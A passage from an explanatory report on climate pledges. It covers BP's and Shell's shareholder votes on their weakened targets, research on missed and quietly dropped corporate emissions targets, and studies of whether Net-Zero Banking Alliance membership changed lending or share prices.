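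The board was about 2.3 billion votes short of the 75% it needed and about 211 million short of a simple majority, so it would have lost even if the rules had required only 50%. The duties survived because the board needed shareholder approval. It had unanimously recommended the change, so it would presumably have dropped the duties if it had been able to act alone.

Holders of another 1.0 billion shares withheld their votes, compared with around 20 million on many routine items. Withheld votes do not count under English law. If holders of more than 70% of those shares had voted with the board instead, the proposal would have won a simple majority and failed only because of the 75% rule. That seems unlikely, since investors who abstain usually have doubts about a proposal. The threshold may also have encouraged opponents to campaign. Follow This told investors before the vote that, after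 the dissent of 2025, the board might not reach 75%.

It is less clear that the vote was about climate. On the same day, the board proposed new articles of association that would have allowed online-only AGMs. That proposal was unrelated to climate reporting, yet it won 47.12%, almost exactly the same share as Resolution 23, and nearly as many shareholders abstained. The similarity suggests that many investors were voting on how the board had treated them. Manifest's *BP's AGM votes* (2026) takes this view, arguing that BP called the Follow This resolution defective without properly explaining why. Still, some investors dislike online-only meetings for other reasons, and the public reasons given for opposing Resolution 23 mostly concerned the loss of information.

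#### What the surviving resolutions protect

The two resolutions cover disclosure and contain no emissions target. Both were in force when BP weakened its aims in February 2023 and February 2025. The 2019 resolution asks for the board's view of whether the strategy is consistent with the Paris goals, so the board can comply by giving one. In its annual report for 2025, after both changes, the board still considered the strategy consistent. It based this view on energy transition scenarios, the company's resilience and its contribution to net zero, according to BP's notice of the meeting.

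BP's shareholders could thus require the company to explain its strategy, but they had very little control over the strategy itself. The reporting duty still helps critics, because the board must put its reasoning in writing each year and they can compare it with the previous year's.

### After the vote

Manifold won 81.77% of the vote at the same meeting. The 18.23% against him was just below the level at which BP would have had to consult shareholders about its chair. The consultation rule did apply to the two failed proposals and to a resolution, coordinated by ACCR, on how BP justifies its spending on new oil and gas projects. Shareholders cast 25.85% of votes for that resolution, against the board's advice.

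BP published its response on 22 October 2026, a day before the six-month deadline. It acknowledged that shareholders had "clear expectations" of greater discipline in carrying out the strategy. ACCR, which helped write the request and so is not a neutral judge, replied that investors had asked for evidence that new oil and gas spending would pay for itself, and that BP had still not provided it. In both 2025 and 2026 the rule led BP to publish an account of shareholders' concerns, but there is no sign that it led the company to reverse a decision about climate targets.

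BP removed its chair, Manifold, in May 2026 over concerns about conduct and governance. Large investors still did not know the precise circumstances in June, according to Offshore Engineer's *BP Faces Investor Questions Over Removal of Former Chair* (2026). The removal came a month after the AGM, but no public record connects it with the climate vote. In September, BP announced that Ian Tyler, already a director, would become chair. The company is due to present its updated strategy on 15 December 2026.

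### Shell asked its shareholders

Shell also held an advisory vote on its original plan in May 2021, and about 89% of votes supported it. Shell acted differently from BP when it weakened the plan.

In March 2024 Shell published a new energy transition strategy, which Gabbatiss covered at the time. The company had promised to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% between 2016 and 2030, and it changed this to 15–20%. It also dropped its target of a 45% cut by 2035. In May it put the new strategy to an advisory vote, and 78% of the votes were in favour. (Shell was then also appealing against a Dutch court's order to cut its emissions.)

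Shell's shareholders voted on the strategy itself, which none of BP's votes after 2022 covered. The vote could not bind the board, which had already announced the new targets. About 22% of the votes went against the plan, and unlike the result of a vote to re-elect the chair, that figure does not depend on opinions of the chair. It was above the 20% threshold, so the dissent rule applied to a vote on climate strategy rather than a director's re-election.

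The drop in shareholder support from 89% to 78% overstates the reaction to Shell's weaker targets, because support for its yearly progress reports had already slipped to about 80% in 2022 and 2023, before the company changed its targets. A vote against the strategy also doesn't show whether the investor wanted stronger or weaker targets. Most public critics thought the targets too weak, but a shareholder who wanted no targets at all could have voted the same way.

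| Company and date | Change | Who decided | Shareholder vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 2021 | Original plan | Board | Advisory | About 89% in favour |
| BP, 2022 | Original plan, with a 35–40% cut by 2030 in emissions from the oil and gas it produces | Board | Advisory | 88.5% in favour |
| BP, February 2023 | That cut reduced to 20–30% | Board | None on the change | Chair re-elected in April with about 90% |
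| Shell, March 2024 | 2030 intensity cut changed from 20% to 15–20%; 2035 target dropped | Board | Advisory, in May | 78% in favour |
| BP, February 2025 | More oil and gas; 2030 intensity cut changed from 15–20% to 8–10% | Board | None on the change | Chair re-elected in April with 75.7% |
| BP, April 2026 | End of the reporting duties from 2015 and 2019 | Shareholders | Binding, 75% needed | 47.5% in favour, so the duties remain |

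### Should BP have held a vote?

The case for letting the board decide starts from company law, which makes directors responsible for strategy. Shareholders control the board by choosing its members. At BP every director stands for election each year and needs more than half of the votes, so shareholders could have removed the chair, Lund, after either weakening of the climate targets. They re-elected him both times by large majorities. Expecting a shareholder vote whenever they lowered a climate target might also lead some boards to set lower targets in the first place, or none.

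Conditions had also changed. The 2022 plan assumed that low-carbon businesses would replace some of the income from oil and gas. By 2025 BP was performing worse than its rivals, and an activist investor had bought a stake. A board that kept to a plan it no longer believed in, only because shareholders had once approved it, would be doing its job badly. This argument is stronger for the 2025 change than for the 2023 one, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine and energy prices had already jumped when shareholders voted in May 2022. However, the record profits that made oil and gas so attractive came later that year.

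Changed conditions explain why BP revised its targets, but not why it did so without a shareholder vote, which was the objection from KLP, Rathbones and Legal & General. Shell faced the same oil market and held a vote. A vote would not have delayed BP's changes, because BP announced its 2025 strategy about seven weeks before an AGM it was already going to hold and could have added the vote to the agenda.

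BP chose to put its climate plan to a shareholder vote in 2022, and the plan received 88.5% support. BP had no legal duty to hold another vote when it weakened its targets nine months later, and it did not hold one. But a company that seeks approval when it adopts a plan, and not when it weakens it, is left with a high approval figure for a plan it no longer follows. The 2022 result doesn't show what BP's shareholders thought of the weaker targets.

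The vote on re-electing the chair was a poor substitute for a shareholder vote on the strategy. Its result combined opinions about the strategy, the lack of a vote on it and Lund's performance, and by 2025 Lund was already leaving. Many investors who disliked the new strategy probably still voted for him because they did not want to unsettle the board or because they approved of its other work. Others may have welcomed the strategy and objected only to how BP adopted it.

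BP would probably have won an advisory vote in 2025, so holding one is unlikely to have changed its targets. Its chair won three-quarters of the votes despite the protest, some investors had asked for the change, and Shell had won 78% for a milder retreat the year before. But without a vote, investors had no clear count of how many of them supported the new direction, and they had a complaint about procedure that they still held when the board needed their votes in 2026.

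Shareholders could have protected a target more strongly by writing it into a special resolution, as they did with the reporting duties. The board would then have needed 75% of the votes to weaken it. Most investors have shown little interest in binding the board to a target. The 2015 and 2019 resolutions had the board's support and asked only for information, while the 2023 resolution on Scope 3 targets, which the board opposed, won about one vote in six.

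## How were changed and missed targets disclosed, and who noticed?

BP and Shell are so large that investors and journalists noticed when the two companies weakened their targets, but most companies attract much less attention. The best evidence on what usually happens comes from targets that ended in 2020. Almost a third of the companies that had set one never reported the outcome.

### What happened to the targets for 2020

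*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) uses data from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies a climate questionnaire every year. CDP asks companies whether they had an active emissions target and, if so, its type, which emissions it covered, its end date and their progress towards it. Researchers can therefore follow a target from year to year and see whether the company stops mentioning it.

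The sample included only targets that covered Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions, applied to more than 80% of the company's emissions in that scope, and ended more than three years after their baseline year. If a company had several targets of the same type and scope, the sample included only the one that covered the most emissions. This left 1,041 companies, whose direct emissions made up about 5% of the world's total. On average, the targets promised a cut of about 24%.

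They then sorted the targets by the last thing the company had told CDP:

- **Achieved:** the company reported full progress or marked the target as achieved.
- **Failed:** the company still reported on the target in 2021, when the questionnaire covered 2020, but had not reached it.
- **Disappeared:** the company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 and had not reached it by then.

Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) achieved their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared.

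The count of 320 is probably too low. A company that met one target and stopped reporting on another was counted as having achieved its targets. The count also excludes companies that stopped answering CDP, because outside business events probably explained most of those cases, but some of these companies may still have had a missed target to hide.

The pandemic explains little of the silence, since only 15% of the targets that disappeared did so in 2020. The companies that missed their targets had not set unusually hard ones.

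### Dropped or replaced?

A 2020 target may disappear from a company's answers because the company expects to miss it and quietly drops it, or because the company replaces it with a more ambitious target that ends later. Jiang and colleagues think the 320 companies are a mix of the two. As a group, they cut emissions about as fast as the companies that achieved their targets, which suggests that some were replacing a target they could have met. But they had also fallen behind schedule more often in earlier years, which suggests that others were dropping a target they couldn't meet.

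The study could check some of these cases by comparing a company's 2020 emissions with the level it had promised, if the company had an absolute target and still disclosed its emissions. Of the 117 companies checked this way, 74 (63.2%) would have missed their targets, according to Columbia News Service. The study could not check intensity targets in the same way because it lacked the output figures.

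If the same share held for all 320 companies, another 202 would have missed their targets. Together with the 88 known failures, that would make 290 of 1,041 and raise the failure rate from 8.5% to 27.9%.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has checked the other 203 companies and they may differ from the 117. Many of the 203 presumably had intensity targets, which the pandemic affected differently because lower output in 2020 reduced a company's total emissions but not necessarily its emissions per unit of output. Some companies may also have missed the old target because they were already working towards a later one.

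The 117 known cases still put bounds on the failure rate. It is 15.6% if all of the other 203 companies would have met their targets, and 35.1% if all of them would have missed. Even the lower figure is almost twice the rate that companies reported.

### Who noticed

Sustainability reports could be found for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their 2020 targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 of those used plain words such as "missed" or "failed". All twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome of a 2020 target had achieved it.

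The press reported on 48 of the companies that achieved their targets and on three that failed: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three had already acknowledged the failure in their own reports, so journalists were probably relying on what companies told them. The news search found no coverage of disappeared targets, but it may have missed some because it used words such as "fail", "miss" and "behind". An article about a company that "scrapped" its target might use none of them.

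Press coverage of corporate climate targets was thin in any case. Aldy and colleagues used a language model to search three US business and general newspapers from 2005 to 2023. The search found environmental articles about 374 companies in their database but identified emissions targets for only 27. Company documents showed that another 301 had at least one target.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for consequences, first with an event study, which tests whether a share price moved more than expected around an announcement. They examined three dates on which investors could have learned of a failure: when CDP released its data, when the company published its sustainability report, and when the press covered the outcome. They found no significant unexpected movement in share prices over three days for any of these dates, and no unusual trading.

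They also compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after the outcomes became public. Missing a target brought no significant change in media sentiment, in environmental scores from two rating agencies, or in the number of environmental shareholder proposals (which they could test only for US companies). However, companies that missed an unambitious target did receive lower environmental scores from MSCI, one of the two agencies.

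These results don't rule out a delayed penalty. CDP released the 2020 outcomes to investors in October 2021, and the data end that year, so they would not include a shareholder proposal filed in response for a 2022 annual meeting.

Companies had, however, received more favorable media coverage and higher environmental scores for announcing the same targets, so a company could benefit from setting a target and then miss it without any measurable penalty.

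The evidence on share prices is less settled. Jiang and colleagues found no significant rise when companies announced their targets, but they tested only 90 companies. The working paper *Corporate Green Pledges* found that announcements did raise US share prices and that emissions later fell at the companies that made them. It identified pledges from news articles, so it covers those the press had noticed. If its findings are right, announcing a target raises share prices more than Jiang and colleagues measured, but many companies also acted on their pledges.

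### The cost of admitting failure

Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell 5.8% and 4.2% more than expected between the day before the articles about their missed targets and ten days after. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. These are only two cases, and a share price can move that much in two weeks for many reasons. But Jiang and colleagues warn that the public may punish companies that are open about failure more than companies that hide it.

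If that is right, a company that expects to miss a target has a reason to stop mentioning it early. Only two energy companies admitted missing their targets, but the sector's targets disappeared at the highest rate of any sector, about 39%. Counting only admitted failures would make energy companies look unusually reliable.

One might expect disclosure laws to prevent this, but disappearance was more common in countries that had them:

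| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with mandatory environmental disclosure | 425 | 69 | 256 | 34% |
| Countries without it | 208 | 19 | 64 | 22% |

The paper offers two explanations. Companies in the first group may face more pressure to meet their targets, which makes public failure more damaging and silence more attractive. Or companies in the second group may overstate their success because the rules are looser. A third possibility is that the laws did not cover target outcomes, since a company can obey a law on reporting emissions without disclosing what happened to its target. The comparison does not adjust for industry or company size, so it does not show that disclosure laws cause targets to disappear.

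Press scrutiny seems to help keep companies to their targets. Targets were less likely to fail or to disappear in countries with a freer press, and companies whose emissions received more media coverage had fewer disappeared targets.

Jiang and colleagues propose that companies announce the outcomes of their targets on a date fixed in advance, as they do with earnings. Journalists would then know when to look, and a company that said nothing that day would draw attention to itself.

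### Where companies put the news

Companies that disclose a change can make it easy or hard to find. Most of the cases below come from *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* by Tatlow (2026), who leads the data work at Net Zero Tracker. Tatlow picked them to illustrate common tactics, so they do not show how often companies use each one.

| Company | Change | Where it appeared | How the company described it |
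|---|---|---|---|
| Air New Zealand | 2030 target dropped | Stock-exchange announcement | "Removing" the target, with reasons |
| Volvo | 2030 cut lowered from 75% to 65–75% | Press release | An "adjustment" |
| Tractor Supply, a US retailer | All climate targets dropped | Last point in a list of five | "Withdraw" |
| Shell | 2030 target weakened, 2035 target dropped | Page 49 of a report, in small print | New target, with the old one for comparison |
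| UBS | Target moved from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a report | "Replaced" |
| HSBC | Net zero for its operations, travel and supply chain moved from 2030 to 2050 | Web page | "Revisited" |
| Finnair | 2020 target no longer mentioned | Nowhere in its 2020 financial statements | Not at all |

Air New Zealand's announcement was the clearest of these. In July 2024 the airline told the stock exchanges in New Zealand and Australia that it was dropping its 2030 target and leaving SBTi, which had validated the target in 2022. The airline cited possible delays to new aircraft, the cost and scarcity of alternative fuels, and uncertain policy support (*Air NZ withdraws from Science Based Targets initiative*, 2024). It kept its goal of net zero by 2050. An exchange announcement is dated and reaches all investors at once, so nobody has to compare two reports to discover the change.

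Air New Zealand still did not give the size of the target, a 28.9% cut in emissions intensity from 2019, or say how much progress it had made. It was due to start reporting progress that financial year, according to ABC News' *Air New Zealand scraps its 2030 carbon emissions target*. The following May it published guidance on its expected emissions up to 2030, which it said it would update every August. Air New Zealand (2025) restated the old target in the notes, so readers could compare the two. But the guidance is a forecast, so the airline would not be breaking a promise if it missed it.

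Other companies disclosed the change within a longer strategy document, as Shell did in March 2024 and BP did in 2025. Shell's report showed the old target beside the new one, though this was on page 49. Journalists will search a Shell report for such details, but few people are likely to search a medium-sized manufacturer's.

HSBC had promised net zero across its own business by 2030, but it edited a web page to say it now aimed for a 40% cut by then. Such an edit can erase the old promise, and then only someone who saved the earlier version can prove what the company had said. Wells Fargo stated clearly on its website that it was ending its targets for financed emissions, but Tatlow found the statement inside an obscure dropdown menu, where few people would look.

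In 2017, Finnair promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. According to Columbia News Service, Finnair did not mention that target in its financial statements for 2020, but it had new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

Tatlow recommends that companies list material changes on a summary page at the front of each sustainability report and explain them in plain language. Tatlow also recommends that they keep old targets online and give a change as much prominence as the original announcement. Companies would probably resist equal prominence most, even though it would cost almost nothing, because few want to publicize a retreat as widely as a pledge.

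### What outsiders record

SBTi keeps a public list of companies with validated targets, companies that have only committed to set one, and companies whose commitments it has removed. It updates the list every Thursday and normally removes commitments once a month, according to SBTi's *Target dashboard*.

SBTi removes a company's commitment if the company promises to submit a target for validation, usually within 24 months, and does not follow through. Stone reported in *Commitment removed* that more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, had lost commitments this way. These removals are easy to misread, because a company may still have its own climate target, or even other targets that SBTi has validated. Air New Zealand did something more serious when it withdrew a target that SBTi had already approved.

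CDP holds the most detailed yearly record, but outsiders can see little of it. Its data agreement prevented Jiang and colleagues from naming the companies whose targets had disappeared, a co-author told Columbia News Service. CDP has also removed a search function that gave the public limited access to company responses. In June 2026 it announced that the private equity firm Permira had acquired a majority stake in its data business.

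CDP's record is also incomplete. Aldy and colleagues combined it with their own database and found that 58% of large US-listed companies with targets in 2023 appeared only in theirs. Companies that answer CDP have agreed to report regularly, so the rest may be more likely to stay silent about changed or missed targets.

Two newer records are open to the public. Salata Institute's *Harvard launches tool tracking corporate climate targets in U.S. public markets* (2026) introduced an online version of the database that Aldy and colleagues built, which shows what each company promised, when, and how the promise changed. In July 2026, Net Zero Tracker released a history of net-zero targets for more than 4,000 governments and companies. This first release excludes interim targets. In early 2027, the group plans to release a tool for tracking weakened targets.

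### How common is retreat?

The consulting firm PwC examined 3,547 companies for a 2026 report and found that 82% had maintained or strengthened their climate commitments over the past year, according to ESG Today's *82% of Companies Maintaining or Accelerating Climate Goals*. The other 18%, about 640 companies, had pulled back.

| PwC's count | Previous year | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 36% | 23% |
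| Maintained | 48% | 59% |
| Pulled back | 16% | 18% |

The share of companies that weakened their commitments barely rose, but far fewer companies strengthened theirs. In the previous year, more than twice as many companies had strengthened their commitments as had weakened them. By 2026, the two groups were nearly the same size.

The number of companies with net-zero targets has also levelled off. In *Global net zero commitments rise, even as U.S. federal government retreats* (2025), Net Zero Tracker counted 1,245 large listed companies with a target. A year later it counted 1,246. Many more companies may have adopted or dropped targets, because the change in the total is only the difference between the two groups. Over that year, the share of companies with a target fell from 52% to 51% in the United States and rose from 23% to 28% in China, as Net Zero Tracker reported in November 2026.

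Validated targets are still spreading. SBTi (2026) passed 10,000 companies with validated targets in January 2026, and its dashboard has since reached 11,860.

John Lang, who leads Net Zero Tracker, overstated the case in a September 2025 press release when he said that backtracking was "confined to fossil fuels and their financiers". The same release said that some of the 30 largest food and agriculture companies were dropping or delaying their short-term targets, and Air New Zealand had withdrawn its target a year earlier. The group's later study of the 50 largest listed companies found that those in finance and in oil and gas were especially likely to weaken their targets, which supports a milder version of his claim.

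The US figures look worse. According to Salvador, the number of companies in the Harvard database with a climate target fell 7%, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024. Takeovers may explain some of the drop, because the database follows companies that were in a stock index in June 2023. Targets remain normal among the biggest companies. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the S&P 500 disclosed one in 2025, compared with 34% of the broader Russell 3000.

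The Harvard database also shows nearly three downward revisions for every upward one, while PwC found slightly more companies strengthening their commitments than weakening them. Harvard's count covers revisions to existing targets at US-listed companies over more than two decades, whereas PwC's covers companies in many countries over one year and treats adding a new target as strengthening commitments. PwC would therefore have counted Finnair as strengthening its commitments in the year it adopted its new targets, whatever had happened to the old one.

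## Did bank pledges change lending, and did investors react when banks left?

Joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance seems to have changed bank lending very little. In the euro area, members did not cut credit to the sectors they had targeted any more than other banks did. When banks left the alliance, their share prices did not move unusually on average, although some of the banks that stayed lost value.

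### Lending by the alliance's European members

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses the European Central Bank's credit registry, which covers nearly all bank lending to companies in the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the registry, 34 had joined the alliance. These were mostly the largest groups, with average assets of €446 billion compared with about €30 billion for the rest, and made more than 60% of all bank loans in Europe.

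Members reduced their lending to the sectors they had targeted, such as power generation and oil and gas. The drop was about 20% in an earlier version of the study. That alone doesn't prove the pledges worked, because lending also falls when companies want to borrow less or when all banks become warier of a sector.

The study used a triple-difference design to separate these causes. For example, a member's lending might fall by 20% in targeted sectors and 5% elsewhere, a gap of 15 percentage points. If non-members' lending falls by 18% in the same sectors and 3% elsewhere, their gap is also 15 points, and joining made no difference. These subtractions remove anything that affects a whole sector at every bank, and anything that affects all of one bank's lending. The remaining difference is the effect of joining, as long as the two gaps would have changed by the same amount without the alliance.

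The strictest version compares loans that a member bank and a non-member bank made to the same company in the same year. The borrower is the same, so a difference in lending probably reflects the banks' choices rather than the company's need for credit.

In this comparison, members' lending to targeted sectors rose by about 1% relative to other banks. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7% to a rise of 5.1%, so the data rule out more than a small cut. Members were also about 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in a targeted sector, and the interest rates they charged in those sectors hardly changed. Their financing of renewable power projects grew slightly faster than other banks', but much of that growth came before the alliance existed.

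The result for mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, is less precise. The strict comparison is consistent with any change between a fall and a rise of about an eighth. It also misses most mining loans, because euro-area banks make more than three-quarters of them outside the euro area. Sastry and colleagues therefore checked a second dataset on the banks' worldwide lending by sector, which rules out a relative fall of more than 4%.

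#### Did members push their clients to change?

Many banks said they would rather help polluting clients decarbonize than drop them. If this engagement worked, companies that borrowed from member banks should have done more than others to cut their emissions.

Companies whose main lender had joined the alliance were no more likely to set an SBTi-validated target. That test has limited value, because fewer than 200 of the roughly 1.4 million companies in the data had such a target by 2023. A better test covered 844 companies in the EU's emissions trading system, which have to monitor their actual emissions. Emissions fell no faster at the companies whose main lender had joined.

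Members' MSCI ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance did rise after they joined, by more than half a notch, where a full notch is the step from AA to AAA. Their environmental scores rose by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. This part of the study compared members only with their own past, so some of the increase may reflect a general rise in ratings.

#### What the study could have missed

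The lending data end in 2023, about two years after the founding members joined and seven years before their first targets were due. Some banks may have planned to cut later. The study also covers only euro-area banks, so it does not directly measure lending by the US and Canadian banks that left first.

A harder problem is that the alliance may have influenced banks that never joined. If its members set a norm that other banks followed, lending to polluting sectors would have fallen everywhere and the triple difference would still be zero. The design cannot rule this out, but it would be surprising if the alliance had influenced small non-members exactly as much as the large banks that signed its commitment.

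### Do other studies agree?

Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with different data in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*. They examined about 270,000 syndicated loans (loans that several banks make jointly to one borrower) from 59 large banks between 2015 and 2022, and scored each loan by the emissions intensity of the borrower's industry in the borrower's country.

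On average, the banks shifted lending away from high-emission industries, and those that signed climate commitments did not shift significantly more than the others. Signatories had cleaner loan portfolios throughout the period, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have credited the commitments with a difference that already existed. Signatories also did not consistently shorten their loans to polluting industries, which would have been another way to reduce their exposure.

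Both studies found that lending to polluting industries fell and that commitments don't explain the fall. But Hale and colleagues mainly tested older and looser commitments, including the Principles for Responsible Banking and a set of recommendations on disclosing climate risks. They tested net-zero pledges only as an additional check, and again found no significant effect. Because they scored industries instead of companies, they would not have detected a bank moving its lending from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one.

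#### Earlier pledges that did change lending

Kacperczyk and Peydró (2026), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, found that some earlier commitments did reduce credit to polluters. They studied banks that made commitments through SBTi between 2015 and 2018, and 2,216 companies that used syndicated loans. Among companies that had already borrowed from these banks, those with direct emissions one standard deviation higher ended up with about 5.5% less total debt.

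They also compared different banks' lending to the same company at the same time. Committed banks were less likely to join a loan to a high-emission company, but when they joined one, they did not lend significantly less.

The affected companies invested less and shrank, yet their emissions did not fall over the next three years, possibly because they sold their cleaner assets and kept the dirtier ones. Their MSCI environmental scores improved, but their environmental spending did not measurably increase. The committed banks do not seem to have rewarded companies for making climate pledges, since they cut credit most sharply to high-emission companies that had announced them.

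Kacperczyk and Peydró suggest that early commitments were more credible because few banks made them, and that once membership was common, a bank could join without intending to change much. They add that widespread adoption leaves fewer differences between banks to measure, which is similar to the problem with non-members described above. The studies also use different data. Syndicated loans make up less than 15% of the portfolios that Sastry and colleagues examined, so early committers may have changed this visible part of their lending more than the rest.

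The most encouraging result comes from banks' policies to stop financing coal, which are narrower than net-zero pledges. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallée, 2025) found that coal companies struggled to replace the lost money, and that companies exposed to the policies were more likely to retire their coal power plants. It estimated a reduction of 0.62 gigatonnes in greenhouse gas emissions.

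| Study | Type of pledge | Effect on lending | Effect on borrowers' emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance | No extra cut | None found |
| Hale and colleagues | Mostly responsible-finance and disclosure initiatives | No extra cut | Not tested |
| Kacperczyk and Peydró | SBTi commitments, 2015–2018 | Less credit for high emitters | None found |
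| Green and Vallée | Policies to stop financing coal | Less finance for coal | Fell |

Coal policies may have worked better because they specify which business the bank will give up, and outsiders can check whether it still lends to that business. Under a target for financed emissions, the bank decides which clients to keep, and whether it meets the target depends partly on what those clients do. Coal was also already in decline in many countries, which probably made it easier for banks to abandon.

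### How an event study works

If membership had little effect on lending, investors might not care when a bank left. Two groups of researchers tested this with event studies, the method Jiang and colleagues had used for missed targets.

To estimate how a share would have moved without the news, researchers usually start by measuring how closely it follows the market. If α is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it responds to the market, then:

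abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Suppose a bank has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, so that its shares normally move 20% more than the market. It announces that it is joining a climate alliance, and its shares move as follows:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.7% | −1.5% |
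| Day after | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.3% | −0.3% |

The shares lost about 2.6% over the three days. The market accounts for 0.6 points of that, and the remaining 2 points are the abnormal return.

One bank's shares can easily move by 2% for no obvious reason, so researchers average over many banks. If a typical three-day abnormal return is 2% in either direction, the average over 40 unrelated announcements would usually be within about 0.3% of zero. An average of −2% would be hard to explain by chance. But if all 40 banks announce on the same day, other news about banks that day affects them together, and averaging does not remove that effect.

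An event study also captures only the price response to news investors didn't expect. If leaving an alliance makes a bank worth 1% more, and investors already think it 80% likely to leave, its price has already risen by 0.8%. The announcement adds only 0.2%, which is too little to detect.

### What share prices did

*The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found that the alliance's founding members lost about 2% of their market value on average when they joined. The paper concludes that investors believed the commitment and expected it to be costly. However, the founders all joined at the same time, so the estimate could partly reflect other news from those days.

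Investors did not react significantly when later banks joined or when banks left. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem attribute this to the alliance's declining credibility as it weakened its governance and lost members. That is plausible for the exits but less so for the later joiners, many of which signed in 2021 and 2022, years before the alliance loosened its rules. Investors may instead have expected more large banks to follow the founders.

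Hartanto and colleagues (2026) looked in more detail at the exits between December 2024 and August 2025, using 102 listed banks. They also found no meaningful abnormal return for the leavers on average. Share prices tended to react more positively for US banks that left than for other leavers. On several exit dates, the shares of banks that remained in the alliance did worse than expected.

The losses for remaining members fit the earlier account of how the alliance broke up, in which each exit made membership less attractive to the banks still inside. But the losses appeared on only some of the dates, and a study that tests many dates will usually find a few significant results by chance.

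### Why didn't leaving move prices?

The lack of reaction resembles the earlier finding that investors ignored missed 2020 targets. There are at least three possible explanations, and each implies something different about the banks that joined and those that stayed.

| | Banks that join | Banks that leave | Banks that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The pledge was costless** | No reaction | No reaction | No reaction |
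| **Investors had already discounted it** | Reaction only if joining is a surprise | Reaction only if leaving is a surprise | Reaction only if an exit changes what investors expect |
| **Political relief offset reputational harm** | Depends on politics at the time | Near zero on average, better where political pressure is greater | Losses if the pressure shifts to them |
| **What the studies found** | Founders lost about 2%; no significant effect for later joiners | No effect on average; US banks did better | Losses on some dates |

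The lending studies support the view that the pledge cost banks nothing, since a bank that doesn't change its lending gives up little business. Kacperczyk and Peydró found no significant change in profitability even among the early committers that did change their lending. But if investors had always thought the pledge would cost nothing, the founders' shares should not have fallen. Investors may have expected in 2021 that the pledge would constrain banks, then gradually learned that it didn't. In that case the founders' shares would have recovered slowly, with nothing left to regain on the day the banks left.

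Discounting fits the difference between founders and later joiners well. It also fits most of the US exits, because after Goldman Sachs left, the alliance's secretariat told members to expect more departures. It fits Goldman's exit less well, because the first departure should have been the biggest surprise. Investors might also have discounted exits because most of the big US banks at first kept their own targets, so leaving changed little.

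Political pressure explains the difference between US and other banks better than the other two accounts do. Republican officials were threatening alliance members, so leaving removed a risk that mattered more to US banks than to European ones. This pressure also explains why remaining members might lose value, since fewer banks were left to share the criticism. But the US evidence is weak because the six big banks all left within five weeks, when many other things were affecting US bank shares.

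The other half of this explanation, that leaving harmed banks' reputations, has less support. A small gain for US banks and no effect elsewhere would also produce an average near zero, without any losses to offset the gain. To show that leaving hurt a bank's reputation with investors, a study would need to find losses among banks that faced little political pressure to leave, and neither study reports that.

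Researchers interviewed more than 80 people at financial institutions, activist groups, and oil and gas companies. In Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, they argue that net-zero alliances never made much business sense and that banks needed little political encouragement to leave. If membership was mainly a burden, leaving should have raised share prices, unless investors already expected it. Hartanto and colleagues found signs that banks left both to avoid political and legal risk and to reduce costs, so the price data do not show which motive mattered more.

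The most likely explanation combines parts of these accounts. Investors probably took the pledge seriously in 2021, then came to expect little from it, and by 2025 saw membership mostly as a political liability for US banks. But their reaction to the exits shows how they valued membership in the alliance, not how they valued climate targets. Wells Fargo's announcement in February 2025 would be a better test of the value of targets, because the bank dropped its own, although one bank's share price on one day could not prove much.

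### How asset owners and depositors responded

Share prices reflect the views of all investors, including many who don't care about climate policy. Pension funds and other asset owners who do care can press a bank directly or take their business elsewhere.

Some investors did not see leaving the alliance as a reason to break off relations with a bank. One told Sustainable Investor that it had "never seen [NZBA] membership as a deal breaker" and looked at what an organization was actually doing. This fits the weak price reaction, and the approach seems sensible given the lending studies.

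The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension told Sustainable Investor that in 2020 it joined other investors in filing a shareholder proposal urging HSBC to stop financing coal power. After negotiations, HSBC put forward its own management-backed resolution in 2021. The fund also asks banks for sector-level targets and credible plans for their clients' transition. It can keep asking for these whether or not a bank belongs to an alliance.

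In an article for Bocconi University, Mazet-Sonilhac described research showing that campaigns by non-governmental organizations also drew deposits away from less sustainable banks. An event study of banks' exits from the alliance would miss such losses if customers left gradually, or if they objected to a bank's fossil fuel lending without knowing about the alliance.

The alliance had lost 20 members by the time it paused its work in August 2025, according to Trellis' *With a key alliance in limbo, banks are risking 'zombie' net-zero targets*. Some investors and campaign groups had concluded that voluntary commitments had failed, and were asking for rules governments could enforce.

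## What did regulators and state officials do when pledges were kept or dropped?

In the United States, officials put far more pressure on banks and investors that kept their climate commitments than on those that dropped them. Republican state attorneys general investigated members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and closed cases after the banks retreated. Regulators in the US, the EU, the UK and Canada can act against misleading climate claims, but none appears to have penalized a company for weakening a target.

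### The Texas boycott law

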